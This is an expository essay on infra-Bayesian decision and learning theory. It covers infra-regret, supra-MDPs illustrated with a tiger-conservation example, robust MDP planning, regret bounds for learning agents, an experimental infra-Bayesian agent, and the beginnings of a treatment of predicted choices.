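One reader found the definition of infra-regret strange because it has three layers of uncertainty. An environment assigns probabilities to observations, a law is a set of environments without probabilities, and the prior assigns probabilities to the laws. The reader understood the reasons for the two inner layers, but didn't see what could justify giving each hypothesis a probability if the truth lies outside the hypotheses.

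Kosoy answered first that infra-regret is a natural measure of learning. It is the difference between how well a policy does and how well an agent would do if it already knew the right hypothesis. Researchers don't have to use it, though, and Kosoy said her group's papers use only uniform bounds, which limit the regret under every law in a class at once and need no prior. Alternatively, the prior can be a set of probability distributions over laws, which gives a definition that includes average and worst-case regret as special cases. Another reader had expected something like this from the start, reasoning that an infra-Bayesian should be as cautious about laws as about environments.

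Kosoy's answer to the question of justification was that the class leaves out the truth but "probably contains a non-trivial law that is a coarsening of the truth", meaning a law that allows the true environment along with many others. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but takes too much computation to use, then replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that contains it and give the law that hypothesis's probability. Kosoy also suggested reading the prior as a list of priorities. An agent should expect to take longer to learn complex hypotheses, so its designers give less weight to the agent's regret on them.

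The second reading is easier to defend. The weights can't be the probabilities that the laws are true, because several laws can be true together. Law X holds whenever law Z does, so an agent that was certain of Z would also have to be certain of X, and the two weights would add up to 2. If the weights are priorities, they don't have to be probabilities, and the proposition holds for any positive weights. The claim about coarsening does need support, and it depends on the word "non-trivial", because a law that allows everything always contains the truth but guarantees nothing. The definitions can't settle whether a real agent could have laws that are both true and narrow enough to be useful, because that depends on the world.

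Another reader, Pathak, suggested keeping classical regret and using the credal set only to express uncertainty about which environment is the true one. Kosoy objected that this doesn't address non-realizability at all, and Pathak agreed. In the example of the bird with three levers, suppose lever 1 fails with probability 0.1 on half the steps and 0.3 on the other half, in an order the bird can't foresee. Someone who knew the order would use lever 1 on its good steps and lever 3 on the rest, and lose 0.175 on average. The best the bird can do is lose 0.2, by always using lever 1. Its classical regret is therefore at least 0.025 for some orders, however patient it is, so by that measure it fails to learn. Gelb's definition compares the bird only with the best guarantee under law X, which is 0.25, and the bird can meet that.

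### Learning to predict with credal sets

Other researchers have built theories of learning on credal sets. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that has to predict an output from an input, as an image classifier does. It has several training sets, each from a different source with its own distribution, and must perform well on new data from a source that may differ from all of them. The learner uses the training sets to construct a credal set, for example by fitting a distribution to each one, allowing a fraction ε of the data to come from any other distribution, and taking all the mixtures of the results. Caprio and colleagues assume that this set contains the distribution of the new data, and derive bounds on the expected error of the chosen model that include the classical bounds as special cases.

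They too need the truth to lie inside a set rather than to be a hypothesis itself. (Their paper uses "realizability" differently, to mean that some model in the learner's repertoire makes no errors.) But their learner has one credal set, which it builds from data before predicting, while Gelb's agent starts with many laws and must learn by acting which ones it can rely on. A classifier's answers also don't change which images come next. The bird sees only what comes out of the lever it steps on, so it has to give up some seeds to learn anything about the other lever.

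## How can an agent plan when transition probabilities are known only as ranges?

The two-lever bird faced the same two levers whatever it had done before, but most decisions change the situation in which the agent makes the next one. The classical theory describes such decisions with a Markov decision process (MDP). In her fourth post, Gelb replaces the transition probabilities of an MDP with credal sets and calls the result a *crisp supra-MDP*. For each state s and action a, it has a loss L(s, a) and a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state. The agent always sees the current state. The real world *satisfies* the supra-MDP if each next state comes from some distribution in the credal set for the current state and action.

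Gelb's example is a population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year a conservation group, which knows whether any tigers are left, either manages the population by fighting poachers or does nothing and spends the money elsewhere. If the group manages the population, the tigers die out that year with probability 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability depends on how well the tigers' core areas are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time with factors such as prey supply. The group's best estimate is 0.20 at 25 per cent connectivity and 0.08 at 50 per cent. If it is confident only that connectivity lies between 25 and 50 per cent, it can use the whole range of probabilities from 0.08 to 0.20.

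| Current state | Action | Probability of extinction by next year |
|---|---|---|
| Extant | Manage | 0.06 |
| Extant | Do nothing | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Extinct | Either | 1 |

### What nature may do

A *copolicy* is a rule that picks one member of T(s, a) at each step, based on the whole history of states and actions. One copolicy for the tigers is "0.20 every year without management". Another is "0.08 for the first five years and 0.20 afterwards", and a third is "0.20 if the group also did nothing last year, and 0.08 otherwise". All three are allowed because they stay within the range.

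The range depends only on the current state and action, but nature's choice from it may depend on the past. If the choice couldn't depend on the past, the extinction probability would have to be the same in every year without management. The group uses a range because it doesn't know what drives the connectivity, so it has no reason to believe the probability stays the same.

If the agent observes the states directly, every copolicy is an environment. The copolicies together generate a crisp causal law, so the earlier definitions of worst-case loss, regret and learning apply. An ordinary MDP has only one copolicy and therefore one environment. Gelb also allows observations that differ from the states, provided the agent can work out the state from its history. For example, a vending machine may show only "coin accepted", but a customer who counts the coins knows how much credit is left.

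### Working backwards

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, the agent can find an optimal policy by backward induction. It first works out the best action in each state at the last step N, then uses the results to find the best action at step N−1, and so on back to the start. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, give the standard recursion for problems of this kind. In Gelb's notation it is

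C(s, n) = min over a of [ L(s, a) + max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ[C(s′, n+1)] ],

where C(s, n) is the lowest total loss the agent can guarantee from step n onwards if it is in state s, and s′ is the next state.

Gelb doesn't specify a loss function for the tiger example. Suppose the group loses 1 for each year in which the tigers are extinct, c for each year in which it manages living tigers, and nothing otherwise. In the final year, management can't prevent any loss, so the group does nothing, and C is 0 if the tigers are extant and 1 if they are extinct. One year earlier, managing living tigers has a total expected loss of c + 0.06, and doing nothing has an expected loss of at most 0.20. The group should therefore manage if c is below 0.14. If it relied on the single estimate of 0.08 for doing nothing, it would manage only if c were below 0.02.

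The best action can also depend on the time left. Here are the group's worst-case losses at c = 0.2 while the tigers still exist.

| Year | Manage | Do nothing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| N−1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
| N−2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | Manage |

If extinction occurs in year N−2, the group incurs two further years of loss. Managing therefore gives a loss of 0.2 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51, and doing nothing gives 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.56.

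The recursion in Gelb's post leaves out L(s, a) at every step before the last. It therefore minimises only the expected loss at the final step, which is correct if the agent doesn't care about earlier losses. For the tigers, it ignores c, the cost of a year of management. In year N−1 it compares 0.06 with 0.20 and selects management whatever c is, even if c equals the loss from a year of extinction. Adding the missing term fixes the algorithm, and the post's later results don't depend on the faulty formula.

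The algorithm is fast if the agent can quickly find the worst distribution in each credal set. This is easy when the set has finitely many corners, because an expected loss is always largest at a corner. For the tigers, the group only has to check 0.08 and 0.20.

### Merging states

A supra-MDP can also simplify an MDP that is too large to work with. Suppose the full model of the tigers has three states, "connected", "fragmented" and "extinct". Without management, a connected population dies out with probability 0.08 and a fragmented one with probability 0.20. If a population survives, it changes from connected to fragmented, or the reverse, with probability ¼. With management, either kind of population dies out with probability 0.06.

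We can merge "connected" and "fragmented" into a single state, "extant". For the merged state, Gelb takes the transition distributions of the original states and all their mixtures, and treats next states that have been merged as one state. The result is the two-state model of the tigers, in which the probability of extinction is between 0.08 and 0.20 without management and 0.06 with it.

The full MDP satisfies this smaller model. To someone who can't see the connectivity, the probability of extinction is an average of 0.08 and 0.20, weighted by how likely each condition is given the past. If both conditions are equally likely at first, the probability is 0.14 in the first year without management and 0.138 in the second, because a population that has survived is slightly more likely to be connected. This is why the credal set must contain mixtures and copolicies must be able to depend on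 history.

Any bound on a policy's loss in the supra-MDP therefore also holds in the full MDP. Gelb defines the merged model's transitions but not its losses. If merged states have different losses, the merged model has to use the largest one for the bound to hold. The next table compares two policies at γ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, with total loss again a weighted average between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Best case, two states | Worst case, two states | True loss, connected at first | True loss, fragmented at first |
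|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never manage | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Always manage | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The bound holds, but under the minimax rule the group manages every year, at a loss of 0.77, although it would lose less by never managing. The loss from never managing reaches 0.79 only if the population is fragmented every year, whereas in the full model a fragmented population that survives has a one-in-four chance of reconnecting each year.

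Averaging the merged states would avoid this pessimism but lose the guarantee. With an extinction probability of 0.14, never managing has a loss of 0.73, which understates the loss if the population starts out fragmented. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares these approaches and finds that the best and worst values of an interval model always enclose the true value, while the value of a weighted average can be arbitrarily far above or below it.

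Averaging can also make a bad action look good. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), Hutter describes two states in which action α earns rewards of 1/6 and 1, and action β earns 0 and 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward should choose α in both states. But α always leads to the first state, while β leads to each state half the time. Merging the two states and averaging each action's reward over the states it leads to gives α 1/6 and β 1/4, so β looks better. A worst-case agent that kept both possibilities would compare each action's lowest reward, 1/6 for α and 0 for β, and choose α.

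The way one describes the sets also affects how much a merged model overstates the danger. Suppose two merged states lead to three next states with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). A model that records only a separate range for each probability also allows (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which is not a mixture of the two. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) calls such extra distributions spurious. Gelb's construction adds only mixtures, so it excludes (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

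Merging gives the theory a practical way to handle non-realizability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) note that an exact Markovian description of the real world would have an astronomically large state space. An agent could not use such a description as a hypothesis, but it could use the two-state model of the tigers. The guarantee holds however complicated the forest is, as long as the real extinction probabilities stay within the model's limits.

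But we can compute the ranges by merging a model's states only if we have the model. Otherwise, someone has to judge how wide the ranges should be, as the conservation group did. If a range is too narrow, the guarantee may be false. A range from 0 to 1 is certain to be correct, but it gives never managing a worst-case loss of 0.95.

### The same rule every year

If the process never ends, the agent cannot plan by working backwards from the last step. Gelb presents a proposition by Alexander Appel and Kosoy that covers this case. If a crisp supra-MDP has finitely many states and actions and a geometric time discount, it has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that the action depends only on the current state.

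The proof starts with any optimal policy. Suppose the agent follows it for n steps and then switches to a policy that is optimal for the state it has reached. The switch doesn't affect the losses in the first n steps, and it can't raise the worst-case loss over the remaining steps. Making this switch at step 0, then at step 1, and so on produces a sequence of policies, none worse than the one before. In the limit, the agent takes the same action whenever it returns to a state.

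While the tigers are alive, the group therefore only needs to compare two policies, managing every year and never managing. Managing has the lower worst-case loss if c < 0.14γ/(1 − 0.8γ), which is about 0.55 at γ = 0.95. If the group used the single estimate of 0.08 instead of the range, the limit would be 0.02γ/(1 − 0.92γ), or about 0.15 at the same γ.

The proof also requires that the agent can calculate the worst case in stages, first for what follows each history and then for the earlier steps. This works for supra-MDPs because a copolicy can choose separately after each history, so the proposition is correct. Gelb states that calculating in stages works for every crisp causal law, but the helper who said whether a coin toss and a ball from an unknown urn "match" provides a counterexample. A bet on heads loses with probability ½, whatever the urn contains, but after either answer the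 worst case is a certain loss. Calculating in stages therefore gives a worst-case probability of losing of 1 instead of ½.

### A game against nature

Every supra-MDP can also be read as a game between the agent and nature, whom infra-Bayesians sometimes call Murphy, after Murphy's law. Both players see the current state. The agent picks an action, and nature picks a distribution from the credal set for that state and action. The agent incurs its loss, nature gains the same amount, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. The agent never sees which distribution nature picked. The conservation group sees whether the tigers survived the year, but not whether their chance of dying out was 0.08 or 0.20. Reading supra-MDPs this way lets us apply regret bounds for such games to them.

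Gelb describes nature as maximising the agent's loss at the next step. This is enough in the tiger example, because extinction is the worst outcome in both the short and the long run, but in general nature has to look further ahead. Suppose it can send the agent to a state where the loss is 0.3 once and 0 afterwards, or to one where the loss is 0 once and 1 at every later step. A nature that looks only one step ahead picks the first, but at γ = 0.95 the second is much worse for the agent. The standard recursion accounts for this because C(s′, n+1) includes all later losses.

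Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that in games of this kind, the agent can guarantee the same loss whether it commits to a policy first, nature commits first, or they take turns. Nature's commitment covers every state and action, so it can include a different response to each action the agent might take.

### The older theory of robust MDPs

Operations researchers had studied the same mathematical object for decades under the name *robust MDP*. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar attaches a set of distributions to each state and action and proves that backward induction and the other main results for ordinary MDPs carry over. Nilim and El Ghaoui reached similar results independently. Gelb's planning results for supra-MDPs are therefore largely existing results restated in infra-Bayesian terms.

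The earlier researchers mostly worked on a different problem, in which the world is an MDP and someone has estimated its transition probabilities from limited data. Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop, using sets meant to contain the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence. The robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report that the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time in a path-planning example, even when they only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

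They also warn that ranges for individual probabilities can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to very cautious policies. They prefer sets of distributions that fit the data almost as well as the best estimate. This advice helps if the agent has suitable data from a stable source, but the conservation group has no such data on future connectivity.

Iyengar also clarifies the assumption behind backward induction, *rectangularity*, which means that nature's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at any other. To show how this can go wrong, Iyengar uses an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability that it is red is 1/3. A rectangular model, however, lets nature use one mix of blue and green for the first announcement and a different mix for the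 second. If all 60 are green at first and blue afterwards, the ball is not green with probability 1/3 and, given that, red with probability 1/3, so the overall probability of red is 1/9. If all 60 are blue at first and green afterwards, the probability of red is 1.

Without rectangularity, computing an optimal policy is NP-hard in general, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gelb's supra-MDPs are rectangular by definition, because a copolicy may pick any member of the credal set at each step.

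This suits the tigers if their connectivity can change from year to year. If it were fixed but unknown, the model would allow variation that never happens. Iyengar shows that the difference doesn't affect the worst-case loss of a stationary policy, since nature can cause that loss by making the same choice each time the same state and action occur. But an agent that remembers the past can sometimes do better when nature's choices are fixed, because it can learn what they are.

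### Hidden states

To represent an unknown but fixed quantity, the theory needs states that the agent can't see. In a *crisp supra-POMDP* ("PO" stands for "partially observable"), the agent receives only an observation determined by the state. A credal set also describes the uncertainty about the initial state. For Iyengar's urn, the hidden state can include the number of blue balls. Nature picks this number at the start and cannot change it between announcements, so the probability of red stays at 1/3.

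Gelb's tiger example comes from an ecological model that also has hidden states. According to *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, the model has a third action, surveying, which is useful because the managers may not know whether any tigers are left. Gelb simplifies the problem by assuming that the managers know this.

Some crisp causal laws do not come from any supra-MDP, but Gelb proves that every crisp causal law comes from a supra-POMDP. Each state in her construction consists of an environment μ compatible with the law and the history h so far. Nature may start with any distribution over these environments. All the Knightian uncertainty is in that choice, and every later transition has an ordinary probability. In state (μ, h), after the agent takes action a, the process draws an observation o with probability μ(o | h, a) and moves to state (μ, hao), but the agent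 sees only o.

A supra-POMDP can also be converted into a crisp causal law. Each of its copolicies, together with the rule that turns states into observations, defines an environment, and the set of these environments generates the law. Converting a law into a supra-POMDP and back gives the original law. Starting from a supra-POMDP instead may produce a different one, because several supra-POMDPs can have the same law. For example, Iyengar's urn needs only 61 hidden compositions, from 0 to 60 blue balls, while Gelb's general construction adds a state for every compatible environment and history.

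The equivalence means that a researcher can describe any crisp causal law in terms of states, but it doesn't give a practical way to plan, since the constructed process usually has infinitely many states. In her last post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb replaces the credal sets in these processes with more general sets to model predictors.

### When the agent doesn't know the ranges either

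Backward induction requires the agent to know every credal set. A learning agent instead has several supra-MDPs as hypotheses and has to act to find out which it can rely on. For example, the conservation group might not know whether the upper limit without management is 0.20 or 0.10.

According to Appel and Kosoy, most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs simplifies the problem by assuming that each credal set is a ball around a central distribution, and that the agent trains in a world that always follows the central distributions. These assumptions fit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building that differs slightly from it. The simulator must be accurate, and the agent must be able to learn the simulated world exactly, so realizability is again a problem during training.

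Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. Their agent learns directly from a world in which nature may follow any copolicy. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with the robot.

Past data are less informative in this setting. If tigers died out at a rate of 8 per cent a year over a long period without management, the upper limit could still be 20 per cent, because the probability may have been at the lower end of the range every year. The agent therefore can't expect to learn the limits and can only aim for low regret.

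Even this is impossible for a group with one population of tigers, because the group can't test the effect of doing nothing without risking extinction, which is a trap. Appel and Kosoy's results for robust MDPs avoid the problem by dividing time into fixed-length episodes that each start from the same initial state.

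## How fast can such an agent learn, and has anyone built one?

An agent whose time is divided into episodes can recover from its mistakes and learn, but Gelb's definition of learnability sets no limit on how long that takes. An agent that needed a billion years to improve noticeably could still satisfy the definition. A *regret bound* is a stronger guarantee, a formula for the most regret the agent can have after a given number of episodes, whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

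In papers on such bounds, the agent usually maximises rewards, and its regret is summed over all episodes. If the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes E, the average regret per episode tends to zero. After a million episodes, a total that grows as E^(2/3) has reached 10,000, and one that grows as √E has reached 1,000. The average falls to a thousandth after a billion episodes at the first rate and after a million at the second.

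### Two bounds for worlds with states

Gelb cites one bound of each kind for supra-MDPs, each from a paper that treats supra-MDPs as games against nature. The slower bound comes from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The agent in that paper sees the state and its own rewards but never the opponent's actions, just as the conservation group never sees which extinction probability nature picked.

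They first prove that the agent can't hope to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. In their example, which works like a combination lock, the agent makes H choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices leads to the high reward at the end. The rule for choosing correctly is the same in every episode, but the opponent randomly scrambles the states along the way, so they give no clue. The agent learns only from the final reward, so it has to get all H choices right at once. With 20 choices there are about a million combinations, and the regret of any algorithm grows in proportion to E until E is of that order. Kosoy had this kind of intractability in mind when she objected to minimising regret against a set of distributions.

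Tian and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the game, which corresponds to Gelb's regret under a law. For each state, their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of this guaranteed reward and a running score for each of the agent's actions. It picks actions at random, favouring those with better scores, and gives more weight to recent experience. It doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, which the agent can't learn without seeing the opponent's actions. With S states and A actions, the algorithm's total regret is at most about H²(SA)^(1/3)E^(2/3), once E is at least H³SA.

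This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions available to the opponent. That matters for supra-MDPs, because nature chooses a distribution for every action the agent might take. If the agent has 20 actions and each credal set has two corners, nature has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of corners to choose from in each state.

Appel and Kosoy prove the faster bound, H√(S³AE). Their algorithm chooses a whole policy for each episode so that it either earns nearly the reward guaranteed under the plausible hypotheses or produces evidence that distinguishes between them. To make forecasts, it runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the forecast falls outside what that hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then win forever, so over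 time the forecasts must come close to satisfying every true hypothesis.

Accurate forecasts would be enough in the classical theory, but an infra-Bayesian forecast can satisfy a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis says that a lever pays at least 0.7 on average, the lever in fact pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast satisfies the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it, and the agent keeps expecting too much. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits from forecasts like this one.

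They also give a test for whether a class is learnable in the stronger sense that total regret grows no faster than E raised to some power below 1. The test uses a number that measures how much regret the agent risks on hypotheses within a distance ε of its current beliefs, which it can hardly distinguish from those beliefs. If this number shrinks like some power of ε as ε approaches 0, and the agent's forecasts are good enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. Exactly how fast regret grows often remains uncertain. For example, when the number shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows roughly as E^(3/4) and the lower bound as √E.

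### Which bound is better?

Gelb presents the second bound as an improvement on the first, which is true for large enough E, but the two bounds assume different limits on reward. Appel and Kosoy assume, roughly, that under at least one of nature's permitted behaviours, the agent can't expect more than 1 in total reward from any point in the episode onwards. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. Comparing the bounds means dividing Tian and colleagues' rewards by H, applying the second bound, and multiplying the result by H, which turns H√(S³AE) into H²√(S³AE). The second bound is then smaller only when E exceeds S⁷A.

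The next table gives the average regret per episode after a million ten-step episodes, each with a maximum total reward of 10. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the table does too.

| World | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Second bound smaller once E exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions | 1.6 | 0.4 | 256 |
| 10 states, 4 actions | 3.4 | 6.3 | 40 million |

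So the older bound is better for a ten-state world after a million episodes, though neither guarantees much. A conservation group using the two-state tiger model would need to manage well over a thousand separate populations for ten years each before either bound on its regret fell below 10 per population, the maximum possible. Real algorithms often do much better than their bounds, but that isn't guaranteed.

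The algorithms also differ in how much computation they need. The one with the E^(2/3) bound updates a few numbers at each step. Appel and Kosoy's must solve an optimisation problem over all policies and all the hypotheses it has not ruled out. A world with ten states, four actions and ten steps already has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. In June 2025, they listed as an open question whether any algorithm could run in polynomial time with a regret of √E times a polynomial in H, S and A. They know of one algorithm that comes close, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's actions. They consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes because nature is not a player with observable moves.

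### Infinitely many levers

In an earlier master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied worlds without states. Each action has a fixed credal set of outcomes, which the agent doesn't know, and there may be infinitely many actions.

One of her examples is a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average traffic on the third road and the average number of people who go out for the evening are unknown constants. How these people divide between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A hypothesis specifies the two constants but not how people divide. The city aims to choose the settings that minimize waiting under the worst possible division.

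Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply, because the division follows no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory allows for that, but with infinitely many actions it needs the reward to depend on the action in some regular way. The reward may not do so here, because drivers might suddenly change their habits when a red light passes some threshold.

Kosoy's algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with every hypothesis in the class and picks the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward.
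2. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis and keeps the average of the outcomes.
3. When this average clearly contradicts at least one remaining hypothesis, it discards every hypothesis that doesn't fit the average.
4. It picks the most promising of those left and goes on in the same way.

The city would first assume light traffic and set its lights accordingly. If the counts fit that hypothesis, waits are no worse than expected, so regret is low even if the hypothesis is false. If the counts don't fit, the city rules out many hypotheses, which can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining hypotheses are nearly alike. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

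Kosoy proves that total regret over N rounds grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of parameters needed to specify a hypothesis and on the geometry of the credal sets, but not on the number of actions. If false hypotheses always differ from the true one by a fixed margin where it matters, regret grows only logarithmically. For a million rounds, the natural logarithm of N is about 14, while √N is 1,000. Appel and Kosoy later improved the √N bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of parameters rather than its square.

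These results require each credal set to come from linear equations about average outcomes, such as "trips to the beach and trips to the cinema add up to a fixed constant". The two-lever bird's hypotheses don't qualify, because "lever 1 fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3" is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. But with only a few levers, the bird can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits.

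### The first implementation

The bounds above are theorems, and someone still has to turn the theory into a working agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents its agent as the first proof of concept. Fourteen joint first authors wrote the paper with their mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted it.

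Like Kosoy's thesis, the paper deals only with worlds without states. The agent has a finite list of candidate policies and chooses the one with the highest worst-case expected reward. It stores its beliefs as a finite set of *affine measures*, each with a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. A policy's value under an affine measure is its expected reward times the scale, plus the offset. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds what the policy would have earned there to the offset.

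The offset solves the problem with the helper, who says whether a coin toss matches a ball drawn from the unknown urn. Suppose the agent has a dollar and can bet it on heads, ending up with either $2.10 or nothing. It planned to bet no matter what the helper said, and it now hears "match".

| | Urn all black | Urn all red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, from the bet after "no match" | 1.05 | 0 | |
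| Total if it bets | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Total if it refuses | 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent bets, as it had planned. Without the offset, it would refuse.

The team first checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian when it has no Knightian uncertainty. In four bandit problems with two levers, its results were identical to a Bayesian agent's. The team also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and so had nothing to learn.

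In a test of Knightian uncertainty, one lever paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The test compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent certain that the first lever is better can earn up to 0.5 less per step than the best choice, while the infra-Bayesian agent can earn at most 0.3 less.

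But the comparison is weak. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed combinations equally likely would also choose the second lever. The infra-Bayesian doesn't learn anything either, and would stay with the second lever however often the first did better. The paper defends this as correct, because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive.

### Levers with a catastrophe

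The last test does involve learning. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the better lever also sometimes causes a catastrophe with a penalty of 1,000. The reported figures imply runs of 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent uses that lever. The infra-Bayesian assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesians in this table choose whichever lever has the higher expected reward.

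| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.60 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.60 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.60 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.40 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian agent that explores more, by picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acting on it, did little better with the wrong prior. Its median regret was 595.20.

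In this test, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever gives a reward more often and then avoids it. In a safe world this is almost the worst thing it could do, since using the less rewarding lever at every step would give a regret of 40. The team acknowledges this poor performance and attributes it to the agent's Knightian uncertainty.

An agent can be this cautious without infra-Bayesianism. Average reward is never higher in the risky world than in the safe one, so the risky world is always the agent's worst case, and the agent should act like a Bayesian who is certain of danger. The first two rows of the table fit this. Even a Bayesian who thought danger much less likely would avoid the better lever. Using it gains 0.4 a step in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so avoiding it is best whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian who started at 50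 per cent would need about 300 uses of the lever without a catastrophe to fall below that, and a run has only 100 steps. The paper doesn't test this prior, or the approach in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening et al.), which gives a Bayesian agent the worst-case prior and finds that the resulting policies are more robust than those based on a uniform one.

The Bayesian with the wrong prior isn't in the situation that worries Gelb, either, because the truth is among its hypotheses. It gives the risky world a probability of 1 per cent rather than zero, and a single catastrophe is enough to convince it. The test shows that a badly chosen prior can do serious harm when mistakes are serious, which Bayesians would accept.

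The experiments therefore establish that the update rule works in code and that caution has a measurable drawback. They are weak evidence that infra-Bayesian agents are better, because they show little more than that an agent built for the worst case does well in it. The agent also learns differently from Kosoy's algorithm. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, her algorithm would start with the safe one, because it predicts more reward, and test it by trying the better lever. That would be a bad idea if one catastrophe were irreversible, but it is how an agent learns to do well in a safe world.

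According to the paper, the agent also handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. This growth is partly due to how the paper defines regret, which compares the agent with someone who knows the true world. By Gelb's measure, always using the second lever in the test with changing probabilities has zero regret, because no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. The team says that work on decisions with several steps has begun.

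A more informative experiment would use a world that, like the commuter's roadworks, satisfies one of the infra-Bayesian agent's laws but isn't a hypothesis of any of the agents. It would give the infra-Bayesian agent several laws to learn from and compare it with a Bayesian agent that has a sensible prior.

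## How does the theory handle an agent whose choices are predicted?

The first infra-Bayesian agent was tested on Newcomb's problem, but it was given the predictor's accuracy in advance. An agent that meets a predictor in the world has to represent it in one of its hypotheses. This is awkward because an environment responds only to the past and the action just taken, while a predictor responds to the agent's policy, which includes what the agent would do in situations that may never come up. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent therefore can't just adopt the hypothesis "it will predict what I do", because hypotheses in reinforcement learning don't have that form.

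Gelb calls decision problems of this kind *Newcombian*. Such a problem consists of a function ν and a loss for each way an episode can go. The function takes the agent's whole policy for the episode and the observations so far, and gives the probability of each next observation. The best policy for ν is the one with the lowest expected loss when ν takes that policy as input. In her last post, Gelb turns ν into a hypothesis that an infra-Bayesian agent can hold. In this hypothesis, Nature guesses the agent's policy, and a wrong guess leads to a contradiction. Credal sets can't conveniently represent a contradiction that occurs with some probability, so she first generalises them.

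### Distributions with something missing

A *contribution* gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the contribution is a probability distribution. The zero contribution gives every outcome 0.

With two outcomes, a contribution is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point in the plane. The contributions fill the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distributions form the side from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a credal set is a segment of that side.

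One contribution lies below another if it assigns no outcome a larger number. The contributions below (0.6, 0.4) fill the rectangle with opposite corners at that point and the origin. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and everything below any of its members. Adding all the contributions below its members turns a credal set into a supracontribution. For example, the segment from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4) becomes a five-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7).

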